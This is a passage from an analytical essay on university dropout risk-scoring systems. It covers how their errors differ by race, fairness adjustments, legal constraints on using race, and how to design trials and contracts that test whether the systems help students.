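| Wrongly flagged, among those who did complete (calculated) | 14% | 21% |
| Success rate among the 30% with the lowest scores | 53.8% | 47.2% |

In Bird and colleagues' model, successful Black students were wrongly flagged about 1.5 times as often as successful white students. Gándara and colleagues found a similar kind of gap. Yet at a given score, Bird's model understated Black students' risk. Bird and colleagues note that they would have reached the opposite conclusion about their own models if they had used the measures common in earlier work.

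Even a perfectly calibrated score produces unequal errors when one group leaves more often than another. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 students in group A have a 60 per cent risk of leaving, as do 200 of the 1,000 in group B. Everyone else has a 20 per cent risk, and the university flags the students at 60 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, will leave | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, will stay | 200 | 80 |
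| Not flagged, will leave | 100 | 160 |
| Not flagged, will stay | 400 | 640 |
| False alarms among those who stay | 200 of 600, or 33% | 80 of 720, or 11% |
| Missed cases among those who leave | 100 of 400, or 25% | 160 of 280, or 57% |
| Flags that are right | 60% | 60% |

The score means the same thing for both groups, and a flag is right equally often in each. But a student in group A who stays is three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the other group, only because more of group A's successful students started out with a high risk. Group A also gets two and a half times as many flags, which is within the range Feathers found at the four universities. Either a well-calibrated score or a badly biased one could produce his figures.

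The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova worked out the general rule in 2017, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes it in a discussion of why the measures conflict. If $p$ is the share of a group who leave, $v$ the share of flags that are right and $m$ the share of leavers the system misses, then the share of stayers who get a false alarm is

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

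For group A this gives $\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times 0.75$, or 33 per cent. If the leaving rate $p$ differs between two groups and $v$ is the same, $f$ and $m$ can't both be the same unless the predictions are perfect.

Virginia's scores weren't perfectly calibrated, but group A can have a higher false-alarm rate even then. Suppose 66 per cent of group A students with a score of 60 leave, compared with 54 per cent of group B students with the same score. The score understates the risk in group A, as Bird and colleagues found for Black students. Group A's false-alarm rate is still higher, at 30 per cent compared with 13 per cent for group B.

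### What a flag brings

If a flag gets students help that works, the students the system misses lose out. Suppose advisers reach every flagged student and their help keeps one in ten of those who would otherwise have left. Group A then keeps 30 more students and group B keeps 12 more. Retention rises from 60 to 63 per cent in A and from 72 to 73.2 per cent in B, so the gap between the groups narrows. Group A benefits more from the system even though its false-alarm rate is three times as high.

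A flag could also bring no help, only a suggestion to try an easier major or a feeling of not belonging. If one in ten of the flagged students who would have stayed leaves because of it, group A loses 20 students and group B loses eight. Retention falls to 58 per cent in A and 71.2 per cent in B, so the gap widens even though the scores, the threshold and the errors have not changed.

A flag could lead some students to stay and others to leave. In that case, A gains ten students overall and B gains four. The university would probably call the system a success, even though 28 students left who would otherwise have stayed.

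This is why no measure of fairness is right for every use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contrasts a screening test that leads to a second look, where missed cases may matter most, with a decision to detain someone, where a false alarm locks up a person who would not have offended. In an early-warning system, a phone call offering tutoring is like the screening test, while a registration hold or advice to leave engineering is closer to the detention decision, though the harm is much smaller. Advisers could take either kind of action after seeing the same Navigate score, so the university couldn't have chosen which error to minimise without first deciding what they would do.

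The larger gains for Black students in Georgia State's trial fit the hope that extra attention helps the group flagged more often. But every student in the treatment group got the extra advising, whatever their risk score.

### Moving the errors around

Developers have several methods for making a model's errors more equal. Gándara and colleagues tried four of them:

- Reweighting gives more influence to successful students from disadvantaged groups when the developer fits the model. It made hardly any difference.
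- The disparate impact remover alters other inputs, such as native language and family composition, so that they reveal less about a student's race. It helped, particularly for Black students, but left gaps.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction builds a limit on unfairness into the fitting itself. It worked best, more so for Hispanic students than for Black students, and still didn't close the gaps.
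- The meta fair classifier fits a second model to correct the first. It reduced the differences in error rates but not in how often the model predicted success, and its results varied more from one split of the data to another.

The first three methods lowered accuracy by only one or two points. The last reportedly raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is suspiciously good for a method meant to make a model fairer. That result needs repeating on other data. All four methods required the researchers to sort students into two groups, so they put white and Asian students in one and everyone else in the other.

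The failure of reweighting fits Bird and colleagues' finding in Virginia that a shortage of Black students in the data isn't the main problem. Education Week (2024) reports another explanation from Hadis Anahideh, one of the researchers: admissions test scores predict college success well overall, but they are closely linked to race, and a low score is a less reliable sign that a Black or Hispanic student won't get a degree.

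Most universities couldn't use these four methods because the vendor controls the model, so they can only adjust its scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on a model they built from 168,550 student records at a public college in Ontario, acting as if they couldn't change the model. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two adjustments favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions treated a group's small size as a sign of disadvantage. Disadvantaged small groups remained poorly served.

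They call the result "fairness theatre", where the figures on a college's dashboard become more equal while the errors made about students stay the same or get worse. The study covered one college and used a stand-in for a vendor's product, but the arithmetic above suggests that others would have the same trouble. To bring group A's false-alarm rate down to group B's 11 per cent, the university would have to ignore two-thirds of A's high-risk students, or 333 people, 200 of whom will leave. To bring B's rate up to A's, it would have to flag 200 of B's low-risk students, 160 of whom were going to stay.

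McConvey and colleagues also describe a hypothetical student whom a model misses. He is an international student struggling with coursework in his third language. The model predicts that he will do well because most past international students at the college finished, so his adviser first hears of him when he fails to register for the winter term. In the Ontario data, international students did consistently get the highest predicted success rates.

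### Whether the model should use race

Removing race from a model, as Texas A&M asked EAB to do, doesn't remove its influence. Iris Palmer, who studies these systems at the think tank New America, told The Markup that a model can infer race from combinations of other data, such as postcode, school name and family income. In Virginia, nine of the ten most important predictors in the course model had different averages for Black and white students.

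The best argument for including race comes from that model. When Bird and colleagues added race, the bias shrank considerably and accuracy stayed the same. The weight on being Black was about −0.3, which multiplies a student's odds of success by about 0.74. If the model gives a white student a 70 per cent chance of completing a course, it gives a Black student with the same record about 63 per cent. The lower figures were closer to Black students' actual results on average, so a college using the model to offer tutoring would have offered more of it to students who needed it.

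In the degree model, built by the same team for the same colleges, including race made the results slightly worse. Race had a tenth of the weight it had in the other model, and that weight was not clearly different from zero. Fitting separate models for Black and white students increased the measured bias a good deal when the college was looking for its riskiest students. These comparisons rely on the simulation that exaggerates bias, so the size of the changes is uncertain, but the contrast between the two models is still a reason to avoid any general rule. Gándara and colleagues review earlier research by Yu and colleagues at a large research university, where adding characteristics such as race left accuracy unchanged and improved fairness only modestly.

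Being Black doesn't cause anyone to fail a course, so the −0.3 stands in for things the college didn't measure, which might include money, working hours or how staff treat students. The model applies it to every Black student whether or not those things are true of them. The weight also gives an adviser nothing to act on. *Universities Use Software That Assigns Race as a High Impact Predictor*, in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, reports the argument of Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, that even with the best intentions it takes "very, very few steps" to go from using race to doing further harm. In American criminal justice, where risk scores have been used for much longer, the models have left race out since the 1960s.

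Bird and colleagues suggest collecting better data, such as school transcripts, surveys of new students and activity on the course platform. If money is the problem, a college that asks students about their finances can help those who need it, whatever their race. That seems better than using race as a stand-in for financial need, though nobody has shown that the extra data would remove the bias. A college that doesn't have the data yet may have to choose between a race-blind model that overlooks some Black students and one that treats Black students differently.

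A university that leaves race out of its model still needs data on students' race to check the model for racial bias. Without that data, Bird and colleagues could not have found that their race-blind model was biased.

### The law

American law restricts the use of race much more strictly than it restricts unequal error rates. When a public body treats people differently by race, it generally has to show that this is "narrowly tailored" to achieve a compelling government interest. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, applied that test to Wisconsin for García Mathewson. Preventing dropout sounds like a compelling interest, but the justification weakens if the system doesn't prevent it, and the comparison of students on either side of the cut-off couldn't show that it did. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union saw a possible violation if the label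 stigmatised students with no proven benefit to offset it. Wisconsin withdrew the scores a few weeks later, without giving race as a reason. In 2026 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction still listed the system's future as under evaluation.

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Pew Research Center expected the decision to mainly affect a relatively small group of highly selective universities, since most others admit the majority of applicants. If courts applied the same reasoning to advising, it would affect many more institutions, because community colleges and large public universities also use risk scores.

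The Education Department took that view in February 2025. It told universities that the ruling covered all aspects of student, academic and campus life, and warned them against using other information as a proxy for race. A federal judge in Maryland struck the guidance down on procedural grounds in August 2025, and the department dropped its appeal in January 2026. No court seems to have decided whether a university may use race in an early-warning system, but doing so is legally riskier than it was when Feathers published his story.

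Unequal error rates across racial groups are harder to challenge when the model doesn't use race as an input. They would count as disparate impact, which is when a practice harms one racial group more than others without anyone intending it. Under a 2001 Supreme Court decision, students cannot sue universities for disparate impact under the main federal law against racial discrimination in education, so enforcement depends on government agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its own rules under that law.

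A university could therefore be in more legal trouble for adding race to the Virginia course model than for leaving it out, even though adding it made the scores fairer to Black students at a given level of risk and leaving it out meant failing to flag some of them. Comparing a model's errors by race afterward is different because it doesn't change any student's score.

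## How to test a system before wide use

Comparing a model's errors by race is one of the easier checks, since a university can do it with old records before any adviser has seen a score. Other claims about a system need a live test, which in a few cases takes years. It makes sense to run the easier checks first, because a system that fails one doesn't need a live test.

| Claim | Study | Compare with | Time needed |
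|---|---|---|---|
| The scores are accurate | Test on a later year group, overall and for each group of students | A simple rule | Weeks, from old records |
| The scores arrive in time and stay accurate | Silent running: the system records scores but shows them to nobody | The same rule, and advisers' own lists | A term to a year |
| Staff make good use of the scores | Trial that shows scores to some advisers only | Advisers with the same hours and no scores | One to two years |
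| The university reaches students | Count of flagged students who reply and come in | None needed | A term |
| The help works | Trial that offers the help to some flagged students only | Flagged students with ordinary advising | One to two years |
| Gains last and nobody is harmed | Follow-up of both trials to graduation | The same groups | Four to six years |

### Old records and a silent year

The university should check what the model predicts before anyone measures its accuracy. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) borrows the idea of validity from social science, where a valid measure captures what it is supposed to capture, and turns it into questions to ask before using a predictive tool. The community college model that counted students who transferred as planned among its failures would have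 done badly on these questions. Its accuracy figures wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they would only show how well it predicted the wrong outcome.

The developer then fits the model to older year groups and tests it on a later one. In 2026, for example, they might fit it to students who entered between 2018 and 2022 and test it on those who entered in 2024. Skipping 2023 imitates real use, where a university must score new students before it knows what happened to those who entered the year before.

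Checking each group separately is harder at a small university. Suppose the system flags 50 students from one group and correctly gives each a 50 per cent risk of leaving. By chance alone, the share who leave could easily range from 36 to 64 per cent, so the university could miss a ten-point bias in the scores. A vendor with hundreds of customers could detect it by combining their results.

Next, the system runs for a term or a year with the scores hidden, which tests the data supply as well as the model. *Academically at risk BCom students Post trial review* (Ho et al., 2026) describes an Australian trial of support for commerce students flagged as academically at risk. Late and unreliable data kept the researchers from running the trial as planned. They couldn't tell whether the support made students use the course platform more, and pass rates didn't rise significantly at any level of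 support. A term with hidden scores would probably have revealed the data problems before the trial. In the control group, 11 per cent failed, compared with about 6 per cent across the faculty. Ho et al. were encouraged by this, which suggests that the criteria did pick out students at higher risk, but 89 per cent of the control group passed without the support.

Hiding the scores means a university may have a correct warning about a student and not act on it. This seems acceptable during a short silent run, because ordinary advising continues and nobody knows yet whether the warnings are any good.

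After the silent year, the university will see what happens to students whose flags had no effect on them only if it keeps some flags hidden. If it flags 1,200 students a year, hiding a random tenth of the flags gives 120 such students a year. After five years, it could estimate their departure rate to within about four percentage points. Without this group, it can't tell whether the flags predicted departures accurately or helped to cause them.

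### What to compare the score with

Almost any model predicts better than chance, so a university should compare the score with a simple rule based on grades and credits. Both should use only the data available on the date when advisers will act. In week five a new student has no university grades, so the score may do much better than the rule. After the first term the score's advantage could be small, as it was in Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' study of German jobseekers.

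A live trial also has to hold adviser time constant, because universities often buy the software and hire advisers together. In the earlier example, the system flagged 200 of 1,000 new students, advisers reached half of those flagged, and their help kept one in ten of the leavers they reached enrolled. Suppose a simple rule also flags 200 students but catches 80 leavers, compared with the system's 100.

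| | Leavers flagged | Leavers reached | Students kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advising | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra adviser time and a simple rule | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| Extra adviser time and a risk score | 100 | 50 | 5 |

A dean who compared only the first and last rows would credit the software with retaining five students, but four of them would have stayed if the same advisers had used the rule. The Georgia State trial can't separate the software's effect from the advisers' effect either.

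### How many students a trial needs

Suppose a share $p$ of students stay without the programme, the university hopes to raise that share by $d$, and each arm of the trial (the treatment group or the control group) has $n$ students. The standard error of the difference between the arms is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. For a four-in-five chance of finding the gain at the 5 per cent significance level, $d$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to pass the significance threshold and 0.84 allow for bad luck. Squaring 2.8 and doubling it gives 15.68, so

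$$n = \frac{15.68\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

In the example, the score keeps five students in every 1,000. A university could look for that gain in several ways:

| Students in the lottery | Share who stay without help | Gain | Students in each arm | New students needed to supply both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 0.5 points | about 100,000 | about 200,000 |
| Flagged students | 50% | 2.5 points | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |
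| Flagged students who answer an invitation | 50% | 5 points | about 1,600 | about 31,000 |

All three rows describe the same five students. The second trial is much smaller than the first because it leaves out the 800 students the system would never have flagged, whose departures only add noise. The third is smaller still, but staff would have to turn away students who had just asked for help. It also could not measure any harm done by the invitation, since everyone in the lottery would already have received one.

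A fairly large university with 6,000 new students a year would flag 1,200 of them, so the second trial would take more than ten years. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the software several times.

Randomising advisers instead of students requires an even larger trial. If each adviser has 60 flagged students, and one per cent of the variation in who stays comes from differences between advisers, the trial needs $1 + 59 \times 0.01$, or 1.59, times as many students. That is about 10,000 in each arm, and more than 300 advisers in all. Showing each adviser the scores of a random half of their students avoids this increase, but advisers have limited hours and may spend more time on those students by spending less on the others. If two more students stay in the first half and two fewer in the second, the trial will show a benefit of four students even though the total number who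 stay has not changed.

A trial comparing the score with the simple rule would be too large to run. In the example they differ by one student in 1,000, and a trial of all new students would need about 2.5 million in each arm to detect that. The practical alternative is to compare the lists they produce on old records and in the silent year, and to buy the score only if it finds clearly more leavers at the date that matters.

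A large effect takes fewer students to detect than a small one. If a vendor claims that its product raises retention from 80 to 85 per cent, a trial with about 1,000 students in each group is enough to check, and many universities could run one with a single year's intake.

### Small trials, pooled trials and staged roll-outs

The Dutch education ministry paid for a set of fairly small trials. In 2012 it invited all 66 of the country's vocational colleges to compete for grants to test their own ideas for preventing dropout. Colleges had to assign students by lottery and run a trial large enough to find an effect (Bolhaar, Gerritsen and colleagues, 2019, *Experimenting with dropout prevention policies*). Thirteen colleges applied and four got money, up to €50,000 a year for three years. Three trials went ahead, testing a longer intake interview, online coaching for parents and stricter rules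 on absence, but none significantly reduced dropout.

Small trials can identify strong programmes, but they can't tell weak ones from useless ones. Bolhaar and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that such trials can stop colleges from rolling out measures that don't work. The intake trial had 743 applicants. If they would otherwise have dropped out at 7.3 per cent, the average at the four colleges with grants, the trial could reliably detect only a fall to about 2 per cent. A measure that cut dropout by a fifth would probably have appeared not to work. Bolhaar and colleagues also cite an earlier Dutch trial in which two hours of individual coaching a week cut dropout from 17 to 10 per cent. About 450 students in each arm would be enough to detect an effect of that size.

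Universities could detect weaker effects by pooling their students. Eleven universities the size of the one above would flag about 13,000 students in a year, enough for the second trial in the table. They would have to agree on the threshold, the help and the definition of a student who leaves, which is hard when each has its own model. The pooled trial would show whether the programme works on average, but not whether it works at a particular university. Each university would have only about 600 students in each arm, too few to detect an effect smaller than eight points.

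A staged roll-out is easier for staff to accept, because every department eventually gets the system. Suppose a university has 40 departments and draws lots for the order in which they start, ten a year. In the first year it can compare ten departments that have the system with 30 that don't, and in the second year 20 with 20. It can also stop halfway if the results are bad. But the estimates will be imprecise, because 40 departments are few and students in the same department tend to have similar outcomes. The comparison also works better for first-year retention than for graduation, because every department has the system by the time the first year's students graduate.

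### Deploy first or prove first?

The case for deploying a system before testing it is that students are leaving now, and a trial that follows them to graduation takes six years, too long to help those who drop out in the meantime. Waiting for better data also has a downside, as Shirali et al. showed. Contacting students costs little, developers can improve a system once people are using it, and ordinary advising never had to pass a trial.

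The best argument on this side may be that a system can be worth buying even though no university could run a trial large enough to prove it. Suppose the software costs $100,000 a year and each student it keeps enrolled brings in $20,000 of tuition. It pays for itself by keeping five students. If the university flags 1,000 students a year, those five raise retention among them by half a percentage point, and a trial would need about 157,000 flagged students in each arm to detect a gain that small.

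In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan question whether predictive accuracy is enough to make an algorithm's use legitimate. Applied to universities, their argument is that accurate predictions can lead to useless or harmful decisions, so anyone who wants to use the system should have to show that the decisions are good. Flagged students didn't ask for the label and often don't know about it. Once every adviser has the scores, no control group is left, as at Georgia State after 2012. Schechtman and colleagues note that few randomised studies have evaluated algorithmic decisions in education, and that programmes that do well in first studies may not do well elsewhere, because staffing, training and resources differ.

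Some arguments for deploying a system before testing it are weaker than they look. Advisers rarely have time for every flagged student, so some have to wait whether or not there is a trial. In the example, advisers can reach 100 of 200 flagged students, and choosing those 100 by lottery creates a control group at no extra cost. Messages are cheap to send, but they have done little on their own in most trials, and advisers are expensive. A system that keeps learning after deployment may learn the wrong thing from students it has already flagged, unless the university keeps some flags hidden.

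The break-even argument is harder to answer. It assumes that the system costs no more than its licence and is more likely to keep five students than to lose five, but a trial that can't detect the gain can't detect the loss either. That seems a reasonable risk if a flag leads only to a friendly call offering tutoring, but it's a bad one if the flag blocks registration or prompts an adviser to suggest an easier major. The university could reasonably start the calls after the accuracy tests and a silent term, and refuse to attach any compulsory measure to a score until a trial has shown that the measure helps. Extra advisers are also worth testing in a trial, mainly because they cost so much more.

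### Who runs the tests

An independent body should test the system, because a vendor shouldn't judge its own product and a university that has already announced a success isn't much better placed to do so. The Dutch arrangement is a good model. CPB, the government's economic research bureau, ran the lotteries and collected and analysed the data. One college sent CPB a list of new applicants every week and got it back the same day, sorted into treatment and control groups, so independent randomisation needn't cause delays.

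The smallest of the four colleges in the trial lost interest after a change of staff, ran its programme only partly in the first year and not at all in the second, and never supplied data on individual students. A trial agreement should oblige a university to hand over the data even if it abandons the programme, because programmes that are going badly are probably the most likely to be abandoned. The evaluators should also register their main outcome and subgroups before they see any results, and publish whatever they find.

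Vendors hold a good deal of what the evaluators need. Schechtman and colleagues couldn't get the old risk scores or the details of the model, even though they worked with staff of Georgia State's own institute. Purdue never released the table that would have settled the dispute about its retention claim. To prevent this, a university could write the following into its contract:

- the outcome the model predicts, the years of data behind it, and every input, including race and stand-ins for it
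- calibration, false alarms and missed cases for each group in a later year, along with the results of the simple rule
- every score as the adviser saw it, with its date and the version of the model
- results of all earlier trials, including those that found nothing
- the right to publish its own evaluation

A model's weights might be a trade secret, but its error rates aren't, even if vendors object that disclosing them gives secrets away. A customer that keeps the model's scores can calculate the error rates anyway.

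### When to switch it off

Before launching a system, a university should decide what would make it withdraw the system, because some people's jobs will depend on it afterwards. Some of these grounds can be checked without a trial. If scores arrive too late to act on, staff should pause the system until they arrive in time. If the score identifies no more of the students who leave than the simple rule does for two years in a row, the university can drop the score and keep the advisers. If the model clearly understates one group's risk, the university should send it back to the developer, and staff shouldn't use it to decide who gets help in the meantime.

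A trial that finds no significant gain is not enough reason to drop a system, because most trials are too small to detect a modest gain. The confidence interval is more useful. If even its upper end is below the gain that would justify the cost, the university can reasonably drop the system.

Evidence of harm should prompt action sooner than evidence of benefit. In a pooled trial, someone should watch each campus for harm, even though only the combined data can show a benefit. *Using Technology to Redesign College Advising and Student Support* (2021), a review by the US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse, reports that in the iPASS trial at Montgomery County Community College, 39.6 per cent of students in the enhanced programme returned the following semester, compared with 43.5 per cent of the others. That is about 74 fewer students out of 1,902, and the difference was statistically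 significant. The other two colleges showed no significant change. The review lists nine results, so one could be significant by luck, but the college's registration hold is a plausible cause. A sensible rule would have been to suspend the hold as soon as the figure appeared and test it separately.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, these are only systems that decide admission or assign students to institutions and programmes, evaluate what students have learned, assess the level of education a student should get, or detect cheating in tests. Predicting dropout is not on the list.

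The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, say that platforms which track students' engagement and progress and give teachers "insights" should not count as high-risk. This suggests that a basic early-warning system would not count as high-risk either. The Commission's online list of examples doesn't include a dropout predictor, either as high-risk or as not high-risk.

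Whether the draft covers a system probably depends on what the university does with the score. The draft includes systems that assign students to particular courses within an institution or determine which level of course they should take next. It likely excludes a tool that prompts an adviser to phone a student, but may well include one that recommends moving the student to an easier programme. A registration hold triggered by a score is harder to classify, because the draft's definition of access includes whether a person may enrol. Having an adviser make the final decision wouldn't exempt a system, because human involvement doesn't change the classification under the draft. The exemption for minor tasks wouldn't apply either, because it isn't available to systems that profile people.

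The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, under amendments published in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, only one of which had appeared by October 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, which may help universities that want to check their errors by ethnicity. The Commission says the high-risk rules are meant to ensure that systems perform accurately and as intended, and that somebody assesses the risks to people's rights. A vendor could presumably meet those aims without showing that its product helped any student stay enrolled.

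The UK Government's *Identification of students at risk* (2023), written for a government taskforce, presented student wellbeing analytics as one way to intervene earlier. It also warned that connecting a university's data takes time and that few companies sell suitable products.

The Australian Government's *Higher Education Support Amendment (Response to the Australian Universities Accord Interim Report)* (2023) legally requires each publicly funded provider to have a policy that explains how it identifies students at risk of not completing their units and what support they can get. This requirement replaced a rule that tied government support to passing half of one's units, which had fallen hardest on First Nations and poorer students, according to the Australian Department of Education's *Support for Students Policy frequently asked questions*. Norton (2023), in *The revised support for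 students policy*, counted more than 50 providers outside the public funding system, where the requirement does not apply.

Australian law doesn't require software, so a university can comply by using a rule based on failed assignments. It doesn't require universities to test their systems either. Providers report to the government by 1 March each year, and according to its *Support for Students Policy* page, the Australian Department of Education accepted all 146 of the first reports as compliant. The template for the 2025 reports requires written answers but makes figures optional, so a university can comply without reporting how many flagged students went on to pass.
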